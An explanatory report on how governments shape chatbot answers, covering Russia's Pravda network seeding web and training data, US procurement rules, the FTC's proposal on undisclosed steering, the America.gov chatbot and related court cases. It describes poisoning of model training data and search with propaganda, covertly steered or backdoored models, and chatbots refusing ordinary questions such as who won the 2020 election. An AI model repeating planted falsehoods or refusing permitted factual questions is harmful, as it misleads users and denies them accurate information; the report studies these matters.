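These results conflict less than they seem to. A chatbot usually resists a Russian claim that reporters have examined and does much worse with one they have ignored. The tests also count different things, since an answer can repeat a claim without supporting it. Greene and Shapiro's low figure is the better guide to what most users see, but someone who asks about a rumour they have just heard might get results closer to GDI's.

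Most of these failures probably arise when a chatbot searches the web. It is less clear whether the network has affected what models learn in training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's digital research lab, DFRLab, found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab expects these pages to skew future models, but they are a tiny share of the billions of pages in Common Crawl.

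Planted text can enter a model, but getting it into a public archive does not guarantee that it will. DFRLab found that Llama 3.1, a large open model, could complete an RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. The model could not do the same for Reliable Russian News, a Russian propaganda site, although the public archive Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. DFRLab could not test whether a model had memorised Pravda articles, because Llama 3.1 had learned from text only up to December 2023.

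A model's origin does not reliably predict its resistance either. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) asked four open models built on Google's Gemma 3 about ten disputed wartime narratives. When asked in Russian, the model adapted for Ukrainian users resisted the Kremlin's account least, and the one adapted for Russian users resisted it most. A government that commissions a patriotic model could therefore get one that repeats its enemy's claims.

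### When nobody gave an instruction

The favourable answers show that China's government influences GPT-5.5, but it does not control the model as it controls one that must pass its tests. If the Party changed its account of an event, a Chinese company could update its keyword list within a week. An American model would keep giving the old account until its developer trained it on new text, and even then, other writing on the subject could outweigh the new account. Margaret Roberts, a co-author of the *Nature* study, cautions in UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* that the study is not evidence that governments control their media in order to influence chatbots.

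Refusals are harder to classify. A refusal is directed if the developer wanted to avoid trouble with Thailand's government, but not if the model picked up the same caution from articles about Thai prisons. A user who wants a flyer gets the same refusal in both cases. "Censorship by proxy" describes the loss to the user well, but it doesn't establish who is responsible.

The Pravda network clearly appears intended to influence models, but it has had limited success. When a chatbot states a planted falsehood as fact, it makes sense to call the answer directed, even though Moscow acted through the web and without the agreement of the company behind the chatbot.

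Other governments may now have more reason to try. Waight and colleagues expect such influence to be strongest when an institution produces a lot of text, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language with little other text online and few speakers abroad. A government that tightly controls the press in a small country could meet all these conditions at far lower cost than building its own model.

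## What has the US government done to shape AI answers?

The United States has no rules like China's on what chatbots may say. Since 2025, however, officials have tried to influence models' answers by setting terms for the AI that agencies buy, advancing a new theory of consumer deception, and sending companies threatening letters. In September 2026, the federal government also launched its own chatbot.

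### Terms for selling to the government

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only LLMs whose developers follow two principles, but it does not bind private companies. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, science and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

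As an exception to the neutrality principle, developers may deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model if users ask for them or can readily find out about them. The order therefore lets companies comply by disclosing the system prompt, the model's specifications or test results. A model with a disclosed slant must still answer factual questions truthfully.

If a company breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable period, the agency can end the contract and charge the company the cost of removing the model.

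The order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, 120 days to issue guidance. OMB's director issued it three weeks late, on 11 December 2025, as memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum sets out what agencies should ask of companies. It covers every LLM that a federal agency buys, including through resellers. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles there too.

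At a minimum, an agency must request the model's acceptable use policy, a summary of how the company trained and tested the model, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Large developers generally publish the first three already. For riskier uses, the agency can ask for more, including system prompts, details of filters, and the results of bias tests that use paired prompts on political topics.

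An agency can also ask about any changes a company made to comply with another government's rules. This could reveal some directed answers, for example if a company had adjusted its model for Beijing or a US state. But the company would tell only the agency, and the list doesn't include changes made to please the federal government.

Vought repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". The shorter version is more even-handed, but it leaves "ideological dogmas" undefined. Suppose a housing agency buys a chatbot for tenants, and an employee complains that it described a history of racial discrimination in mortgage lending. One official might consider this historical accuracy, which the first principle protects, while another might consider it DEI. Neither document contains a rule for deciding. If the agency objects, the company can change the answer, defend it as true or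 disclose the instruction behind it. If the company refuses to take any corrective action, the agency can terminate the contract for default.

The memorandum doesn't require agencies to publish what companies disclose or which answers the agencies complain about, so a company could have changed its model because of the order without the public finding out. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it, but the order has no end date. A later president could apply the order's vague terms to different ideologies.

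### How agencies have applied the terms

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter of 8 May to its contracting officers, contains a full contract clause that turns the two principles into contractual obligations.

The clause is stricter than the order in some ways. A model's default answers must not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint unless the user asks for a particular perspective. The clause omits the order's other exception, for judgments that users can readily find out about. The contractor must test for political bias, repeat its checks at least once a year unless the department sets another schedule, and warn the department before making changes that could affect neutrality. If officials find systematic bias,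 the contractor must correct it at its own expense, for instance by adjusting the model. A contractor that fails to do so could lose payments, receive a bad performance record or lose the contract.

The two principles can also conflict, and the clause sets no priority between them. If a member of the public asks an Energy Department chatbot whether burning fossil fuels warms the planet, a truthful answer disadvantages the viewpoint that it does not. The clause also has a large gap, because the department has so far left out the management and operating contracts under which outside organisations run its national laboratories.

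The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for much of the government, so its terms could affect more companies than a single department's. GSA's first draft of a standard clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to all contracts for AI capabilities. GSA published that draft on 6 March and a revision on 17 June (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The revision applies only where an LLM processes government data, according to the law firm PilieroMazza.

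Much of the revised clause concerns data security, including a ban on training models with government data. But contractors would also have to ensure that a model is "developed and monitored" under the two principles, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. PubKGroup, which covers government contracting, adds that the government could evaluate models and demand corrections. The clause was still a proposal when the comment period ended on 3 August.

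### Undisclosed steering as deception

The FTC's proposal would reach far more companies, because it concerns AI systems sold to anyone. On 1 July 2026 the agency proposed a policy statement on how the existing federal ban on deceptive practices applies to these systems. According to the law firm Steptoe, the reasoning is that people use AI systems to get accurate answers, and companies market the systems as able to provide them. Users also tend to trust the answers. The FTC cites one developer's finding that consumers accept them without further checking more than 90 percent of the time. Users can therefore reasonably expect a company to put accuracy first unless it tells them otherwise. A company that deliberately steers its model towards another goal without telling users is probably deceiving them, whatever its motive.

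Honest mistakes, including facts a model makes up, would not count as deception. A company could also protect itself by telling users clearly and prominently that its model puts certain goals ahead of accuracy. A general disclaimer would probably not be enough, and Steptoe finds little guidance on what would be.

The motives the FTC lists include obeying a state law, responding to public pressure over politically sensitive answers, and promoting the developer's own views. By the same logic, a company that secretly slanted its model to please the White House would also be deceiving its customers. But the agency seems unlikely to bring such a case, since its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, presents the policy as advancing the president's goals for AI.

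The proposal mainly targets Colorado's AI Act. In its announcement, the FTC argues that the act appears to force companies to alter their models' output to advance "the state's ideological objectives". The state had banned "algorithmic discrimination", in which AI output leads to decisions that disfavour certain people. Suppose a lender's model recommends rejecting applicants from certain neighbourhoods, and this mostly affects one racial group. A developer might adjust the recommendations to comply with Colorado's law, and the FTC would treat an undisclosed adjustment as deception. The FTC also argues that federal law overrides the act wherever the two conflict. Trump had requested a statement on this subject in a December 2025 executive order about state laws that require changes to models' "truthful outputs".

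Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed its landmark AI rules when the FTC acted. The FTC's text, which Compliance Alliance reproduces in part in *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), refers to the "recently revised" act, so the dispute now concerns the replacement rules. Steptoe notes that the proposal does not itself preempt any state law and that the courts may reject the FTC's argument.

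A policy statement is normally an agency's least binding form of guidance, according to another law firm, BCLP. It carries no penalty of its own, and the FTC would still have to bring a case against a company under the existing law. The Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal at the end of August, and the agency doesn't appear to have adopted a final version since. Companies may react anyway, as BCLP advised its clients to review their AI tools and disclosures without waiting for a final version.

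Some critics dispute the proposal's facts. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, objects that the FTC identifies no false advertisement or deceived consumer. The article compares the proposal with the agency's 1978 plan to limit television advertising of sugary food to children, after which Congress curbed the agency's powers. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the FTC misunderstands both how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means. Post-training always steers a model in some direction, so there is no unsteered version to measure the distortion against.

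The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the assumption that reducing bias makes a model less accurate. The effect depends on the case. If a hiring model marks women down because a company used to employ mostly men, correcting it may help it predict job performance better. But correcting an image generator for bias makes it less accurate if it then draws America's founders as a racially diverse group.

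Others object to the FTC's role. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) believes that the proposal exceeds the powers Congress gave the FTC and damages the agency's credibility by tying it to a political agenda.

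### The Missouri letters

According to Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta in July 2025 because their chatbots had allegedly given Trump the same low ranking on antisemitism. Bailey argued that the companies promise unbiased facts, so a biased answer deceives their customers. The FTC proposed a similar legal theory a year later.

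It fits this case badly because the prompt asks for a judgment. Bailey called the ranking "a straightforward historical question", but there is no agreed measure of how presidents have dealt with antisemitism. The letters also demanded all documents about suppressing or down-ranking any input in order to produce a "deliberately curated response". Platformer notes that this could cover almost everything a company has written about training its models. Complying would therefore be expensive even if Bailey never went to court.

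Republican officials had themselves objected to this kind of pressure. Missouri and Louisiana sued the federal government for pressing social networks to remove posts about COVID-19 and other subjects. In March 2025, Representative Jim Jordan subpoenaed 16 technology companies to find out whether the Biden administration had pushed them to censor lawful speech in their AI products.

Two law professors told Platformer that the companies had a strong constitutional defence, but one of them, Evelyn Douek of Stanford, thought this might matter little if companies preferred to appease politicians. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft either declined to comment or did not respond, and it is unclear whether any of them changed an answer because of the letters. The election officials' complaint about Grok in 2024 had a much clearer effect, though X did not do exactly what they wanted. According to Fortune,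 they asked it to send users to CanIVote.org, which their national association runs, but X chose Vote.gov.

### The government's own chatbot

The US government can shape AI answers without threats on its own site, America.gov, which it launched on 29 September 2026 to help people find federal services and information. The site's chatbot runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Reporters immediately asked it about claims that Trump disputes. *Trump's New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election* (Katz, 2026) describes an answer that cited the National Archives' count of 306 electoral votes for Biden and 232 for Trump. The Associated Press got similarly direct answers, according to *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026). Those answers attributed recent global warming largely to human emissions and stated that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president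 more than twice.

The refusals that followed were less consistent than they first seemed. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) compared the results of several Axios journalists and found that only some of them got answers.

| When | What the chatbot did | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September, at first | Named Biden as the winner in 2020 | Katz |
| 29 September, during Trump's launch event | Refused questions about the 2020 election, Trump's impeachments and his felony convictions | Weissert |
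| 30 September, about 9:15 am | Refused questions about the 2020 election, the Capitol attack of 6 January 2021 and Barack Obama's birthplace | Lotz |
| 30 September | Told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won | Lotz |
| 30 September | Declined to discuss fraud in 2020 but still contradicted Trump on inflation | The Straits Times |
| 30 September, by late afternoon | Answered the questions it had refused that morning | Lotz |

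The reason for these changes can only be inferred. Fortune reported in a headline that the White House had made the chatbot stop answering, but the reporters' tests show only that the answers changed. The timing looks suspicious. The refusals began while Trump was still speaking and covered subjects that embarrass him. Democrats were also publicising the answers that day. Senator Adam Schiff called one "a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration", according to The Straits Times.

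There are also innocent explanations. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel agency, told Lotz that a question about an election result might be close to the point at which a model refuses political questions, so it sometimes answers and sometimes refuses. Gemini and Grok might also handle the question differently. The site stores some answers for up to two hours, which could help explain why users got different replies on the same morning. Rumman Chowdhury of the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation agreed that chance could be responsible, but thought the restrictions might also be aligning the answers with what the president or his party wants.

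A standing instruction to avoid political commentary would explain much of the pattern, because each model would have to classify an election result as political or not. Someone may also have tightened that instruction on launch day and relaxed it the next day. Since the answers came back, a lasting order to protect the president is unlikely, but this doesn't rule out a brief one. The White House told reporters only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate and reliable information.

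The site's operators could settle the question by publishing the chatbot's instructions and the dates they changed them. The GSA did not immediately respond when Lotz asked about the chatbot's restrictions. The budget office's memorandum lets agencies demand system prompts from companies, but it doesn't require agencies to publish their own. Still, a chatbot that won't give the official result of an election hardly meets the government's own standard of truth-seeking. The site will matter more from early 2027, when the administration plans to let people use it to complete forms and applications, such as those for Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people.

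### The administration's case and the replies

The order gives three examples of slant. An image generator changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope, America's founders and Vikings. Another model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. A third advised against "misgendering" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. These are selected anecdotes, so they don't measure how models lean overall. But the first is bad history and the second is unequal treatment, and users had good reason to object to both.

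The case doesn't depend on how common such failures are. The Oversight Board's tests suggested that developers' choices explain much of the variation in models' political answers, and users rarely see those choices. A civil servant drafting a letter for the public needs a tool that does not favour one party. Governments routinely set terms for what they buy, and a company that dislikes the terms can turn down the contract. The order also says the government should be "hesitant" to regulate models in the private marketplace, and it accepts disclosure as an alternative to removing a slant. The FTC's proposal also has some outside support. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a foreign policy think tank, agrees that the integrity of AI systems has become a consumer protection issue.

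Critics reply that "neutral" will mean whatever the administration wants. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, predicts in *How Trump’s AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) that companies will feel pressure to adopt official views on climate change, gender and workplace discrimination. Companies could block questions with filters, but filters are crude. ChatGPT once refused prompts about the Harvard professor Jonathan Zittrain, yet answered if the user added a middle initial. Companies could also tell a model to treat Trump's executive orders as authoritative sources, which users would be much less likely to notice.

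The Brennan Center also expects the effects to spread beyond government. Companies build consumer products on the same models, so a student researching climate change might get much the same answer as an official at the Environmental Protection Agency. The Center accepts that the order gives companies some leeway, and that they might change their publicity more than their models. It worries more that one answer will go viral and offend the administration, which could then threaten to cancel the company's contracts.

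*Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025), from the think tank Brookings, makes a similar complaint about vagueness and adds that the cost of guessing what officials want will be hardest on small developers. It also notes that the administration, in its wider AI plan, tells NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its guidance on AI risks, which makes it harder to believe that officials will apply "neutrality" evenly. Brookings discloses that Google, Meta, Microsoft and IBM are among its donors, and some of these companies sell models that the order covers.

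Both critiques appeared within about ten days of the order, before the budget office had explained how it would work. The memorandum's minimum requirements are modest, and no agency has to demand a particular view on climate change. Fourteen months after the order, the government's chatbot on America.gov still attributed global warming to fossil fuels and named Biden as the winner of the 2020 election. Google and xAI had evidently not trained their models to repeat the president's views on these subjects. However, the chatbot draws on federal documents, so its answers can't show whether the companies made subtler changes. The critics' objection that the order is vague still applies, because nobody has defined "ideological dogma".

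### How the measures compare with China's

Brookings compares the order to China's requirement that AI output follow Communist Party ideology. The comparison is partly fair and partly misleading.

| | China's rules | US measures |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Every company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China | Companies that sell LLMs to federal agencies, and potentially all AI companies under the FTC's proposal |
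| Restricted content | A list that includes harming the nation's image | Undisclosed ideological slant, with DEI as the order's only example |
| Approval before launch | A security assessment and filings with the regulator | None for consumer products |
| Can a company keep a slant by disclosing it? | No | Yes, under the order and the FTC's proposal, but not under the Energy Department's clause |
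| Penalties | Warnings, suspension of the service, and prosecution in serious cases | Loss of a contract and the cost of removing the model, or an FTC case |

Officials in both the US and China use broad terms, which gives cautious companies a reason to restrict their models more than the written rules require. The Energy Department's bias tests also resemble China's question banks in form, but they check whether a model favours one side. China's question banks check whether a model refuses forbidden requests and avoids forbidden content.

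The federal order singles out one side's ideas as dogma, which is why critics see viewpoint discrimination in it, but it doesn't protect the president from criticism. Bailey came closer to protecting him when he sent letters threatening companies over an unflattering answer about the president. In that respect, the letters resemble China's rule on the nation's image more than any of the federal measures do, but they came from one state official and led to no known lawsuit.

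An American company that objects to the order can publish the instruction behind a disputed answer, or give up the contract and keep selling the same model to everyone else, but a Chinese company can do neither if it wants to offer its chatbot to the public in China.

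## Would US law stop a government from dictating answers?

US law would probably stop a government from openly ordering chatbots to repeat an official answer. It protects less against pressure applied in private or through contracts, and very little against a chatbot that the government runs itself. The main safeguard is the First Amendment to the Constitution, which bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. But the Supreme Court has never decided whether the amendment covers what an AI model writes.

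### Whose speech is a model's answer?

If a government restricts an AI model's answers, the company that trained the model, the user who wrote the prompt and anyone who reads the reply could each claim a right to free speech. They could do so even if AI itself has no more constitutional rights than a vacuum cleaner, a view Sunstein admits is tempting.

The company's claim rests mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that social networks express themselves when they choose and arrange the posts they show. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three advocacy groups, argue that developers make similar choices when they select training text, post-train models and write instructions. The groups also cite *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which gave video games full protection even though what appears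 on the screen depends on the player.

Users can be speakers too. Someone who asks an AI model for a protest flyer, changes the wording and hands it out is expressing an opinion, even though the model wrote the first draft.

In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) considers the claim based on the reader's rights the strongest, because it doesn't depend on finding a human author. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Post Office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad only if the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it burdened the American addressee's rights. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court rejected a law that made booksellers responsible for the content of every book in their shops, because booksellers would then stock fewer books. Barthold applies the same reasoning to an AI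 company that drops answers to avoid trouble with the government.

Sunstein also relies on listeners' rights, and concludes that viewpoint discrimination is unconstitutional even when aimed at AI. But his article lists it as an unanswered question whether the First Amendment protects people who want to read something from AI.

The main argument against First Amendment protection is that no person chose the chatbot's exact words. Unlike a newspaper editorial, which an editor reads before it is printed, a chatbot's reply reaches the user before any employee has read it. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt about whether a platform makes an expressive choice when it leaves its decisions to an AI tool.

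In 2025, a federal judge in Florida considered whether chatbot output counts as speech. A mother had sued Character.AI after her teenage son killed himself following conversations with one of its chatbots, and the company asked the judge to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. The judge refused, writing that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech. This early trial court ruling doesn't bind other judges, and the case settled before an appeals court reviewed it.

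Barthold thinks the ruling was wrong and warns that, if a model's output were not speech, the government could dictate what it must say. That is a reason to want protection, but it doesn't show that existing law provides it. The doubt about whether output reflects human choice is weakest for the political answers at issue here. A company that trains its model to refuse questions about elections, for example, has made a deliberate choice. The company has a weaker claim to protection for a reply that nobody planned, but that would not affect a reader's right to receive the reply. Courts will therefore probably protect most political answers, either as the company's speech or under the reader's right to receive them.

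The same protection can help a company whose choices suit a foreign government. In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), pro-democracy activists in New York sued the Chinese search engine for leaving their writing out of its results. A federal judge ruled for Baidu because the First Amendment protected its editorial judgment. A law that forbade DeepSeek to give Americans slanted answers could be challenged on the same grounds.

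### A law that requires the official answer

How well these rights work depends on the method a government uses. Suppose a future administration says its new treatment programme has cut overdose deaths. Most researchers disagree, but officials want chatbots to give the administration's account.

If Congress required every public chatbot to say that a government programme works, a company that sued would first have to persuade the court that its model's answers are its own speech. If it succeeded, the rule against compelled speech would apply. The Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943) that schools could not make children salute the flag, and in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) that Florida could not make newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. The government would have to show that it had a compelling interest and no less restrictive way to serve it.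 It would almost certainly fail, because it could publish the claim on its own websites instead.

Courts allow some compulsory disclosures by businesses, but generally only of "purely factual and uncontroversial information", in the words of *Zauderer* (1985). Officials who said they were only requiring facts would generally have to meet that standard. A list of a medicine's ingredients would qualify, but a disputed claim about a government programme would not. Even proving that the model's own answer was false might not help the government. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court struck down a law against lying about military honours and refused to let the government punish falsehoods merely to keep public discussion truthful.

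If the court followed the Florida judge and found that the answers were not the company's speech, the case would depend on readers' rights. Those rights work well against a law that removes an answer, but less well against one that only adds an official sentence at the end, since the reader has lost nothing. Whether the company counts as a speaker therefore matters most when a government wants to add something.

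### A condition in a government contract

The administration could instead act as a customer. If the health department buys a chatbot for its staff, it can probably require the chatbot to give the official account of the programme. Even Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which oppose the FTC's proposal, accept that the government may generally decide what speech it adopts through the products it buys.

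The department would have much more trouble if the contract also covered the company's public chatbot. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government may set conditions that define the programme it is paying for, but it may not use the money to control what recipients say outside that programme. This limit, part of the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, applies even though nobody has to take the money.

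The difficult case lies between these two. Suppose the contract covers only the department's copy, but the company finds it cheaper to train one model for everybody. The public would then get the official answer too, as the Brennan Center feared when it criticised the 2025 order on "woke" AI. No clause would have required this, and a court would probably see it as the company's business decision. Someone challenging the contract would need evidence that officials had intended to reach the public version, and officials who did intend this would have good reason not to write it down.

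### A private threat

Officials might also avoid written terms. Suppose the head of an agency reviewing a merger calls the company's chief executive, complains about the chatbot's answer on overdose deaths, and says the review would go more smoothly if the answer changed.

Officials may criticise companies and try to persuade them, but they may not use threats to suppress speech. The Supreme Court confirmed this unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it and had offered to go easy on one insurer's unrelated violations if it complied. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts consider the official's words and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned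 consequences. The imagined phone call would probably count as coercion. The same question applies to the Missouri attorney general's letters about ChatGPT's ranking of presidents, since they came from an official with power to investigate.

Somebody still has to sue, and the company may care more about its merger than about one answer. Its users would have to prove standing, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and several social media users sued over federal pressure on platforms to remove posts about COVID-19. The Supreme Court ruled that they lacked standing, without deciding whether the pressure was illegal. They had not shown that a particular official had caused a particular platform to restrict their posts, or that this was likely to happen again.

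A chatbot user would find causation even harder to prove. People whose posts disappear at least know which posts are gone. A chatbot's answer could change because an official called the developer, but also because of new training data, the developer's own caution or chance, and the user usually can't tell which.

### A government's own chatbot

The administration would have the most freedom with a chatbot of its own. The First Amendment restricts the government's power over private speech but doesn't require the government to be neutral when it speaks for itself. In *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), the Supreme Court let a city choose which monuments to display in its park, because permanent monuments were the city's own speech. By the same reasoning, America.gov could praise the treatment programme and leave out its critics. Google and xAI supply the site's models, but that would probably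 not matter if federal officials wrote the chatbot's instructions.

A user who disliked the answer would have to rely on elections, the press or laws other than the First Amendment. But the government would still have to respect users' own speech. When people can apply for benefits through America.gov, officials could not have it turn applicants away for criticising the president.

The government also can't turn private speech into its own by approving it. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), it argued that registered trademarks were government speech. The Supreme Court disagreed and warned that the government-speech doctrine was "susceptible to dangerous misuse". Certifying a chatbot as "accurate" would therefore not let federal officials edit its answers.

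### The dispute over the FTC's proposal

The FTC's plan to treat undisclosed ideological steering as deception doesn't fit neatly into any of these four cases. Its best defence is that, as Sunstein notes, the First Amendment doesn't protect false commercial advertising. On this view, a company's promise of accuracy deserves no protection if the company secretly aims at something else.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation reply that the FTC may punish a false claim about a product but may not regulate the content of an expressive product. The agency's earlier AI cases concerned claims, such as one that a chatbot could replace a lawyer, and the usual remedy is for the company to stop making the claim. Under the proposal, a company that had advertised accuracy would have to build a model that the FTC considered accurate or publish a prominent statement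 about its own ideological aims. The groups object that such a statement would be compelled speech because it isn't a neutral fact about the product. They also see viewpoint discrimination in the FTC's examples of aims that might suppress accuracy, which include "so-called 'equity'".

Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *Comments of the R Street Institute*, a free-market think tank, object to how the FTC would have to enforce the policy, even though they share its dislike of state AI laws. Officials would have to decide whether a model's answers matched the company's stated ideology. The government would then be judging ideology, and Purnell and Thierer expect future administrations to use that power for their own political ends. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, also raises First Amendment concerns, and the libertarian Cato Institute urges the FTC to show restraint.

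The strength of an FTC case would depend on what the company had promised. If a company advertised that it never adjusts its model's political answers, but its system prompt told the model to avoid criticising one party, the FTC could prove the advertisement false by producing the prompt, without deciding which political answers are correct. That case would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. If the company had promised only "accurate" answers, the FTC would have to persuade a court that it knew the accurate answer to a political question. TechFreedom (2026) notes that the agency has generally avoided First Amendment trouble by limiting itself to commercial speech. It believes the FTC could repair the statement by modelling it on the agency's own 1983 framework for deception.

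A policy statement can affect speech even if it isn't binding. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it considered objectionable for young people. It had no power to ban the books, but distributors withdrew them to avoid prosecution. The Supreme Court held this informal system unconstitutional. An AI company could make the same argument against the FTC, but it would have to be willing to sue its regulator.

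### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 Anthropic sued the government after a dispute with the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, over what the military could use Claude for. The dispute was not about what Claude says about politics, but it shows what the government can do to an AI company that refuses its terms.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop its usage restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons and argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. The department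 didn't want a supplier to have a veto over lawful military operations.

On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the military exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Hegseth warned that the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

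Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March, a senior official emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close here" to an agreement.

The department had relied on two laws, which send challenges to different courts, so Anthropic sued twice. The courts reached opposite results:

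| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court | Federal appeals court (D.C. Circuit) |
| Law behind the designation | A military procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most of its claims | 25 September: for the department, by two votes to one |

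The California judge found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and the memorandum justifying the designation cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) also questioned the retaliation claim.

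The order of events gives the government some support. Hegseth tied the threat to the contract terms two days before Anthropic's public refusal. But the judge noted that nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press, and that the restrictions had been in place for two years without causing distrust. The bans also went much further than the contract. They barred the department's contractors from using Claude for unrelated work, which was unnecessary if the department only wanted a different supplier.

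The California ruling rests on what Anthropic and its chief executive said, not on what Claude writes. The judge expressly left the company's viewpoint-discrimination claim undecided, so the ruling does not settle whether a model's output is speech.

In Washington, the majority accepted the department's fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing military tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press). Citizens might similarly worry about officials secretly steering a model. In the California case, the department had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, because the company has no access to it, but still argued that a future model might contain hidden changes. Naseh and colleagues' Taiwan experiment showed that such changes are technically possible.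 But the California judge found no concrete reason to believe that Anthropic had tried or planned anything similar, and the department tests each new model before using it.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

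Until then, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. If a future department demanded that a company's public chatbot describe a war in official terms, the company would have a stronger First Amendment case than Anthropic had, because the demand would directly concern speech. But officials could present the refusal as a sign that the company was untrustworthy, and the Washington ruling would help them defend excluding it from military work.

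### Winning in court and escaping the pressure

Anthropic won its first order within 17 days of suing, which is fast for a court. But by then, a business partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had already switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred corporate customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's measures. The company estimated that the full restrictions would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, calling this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

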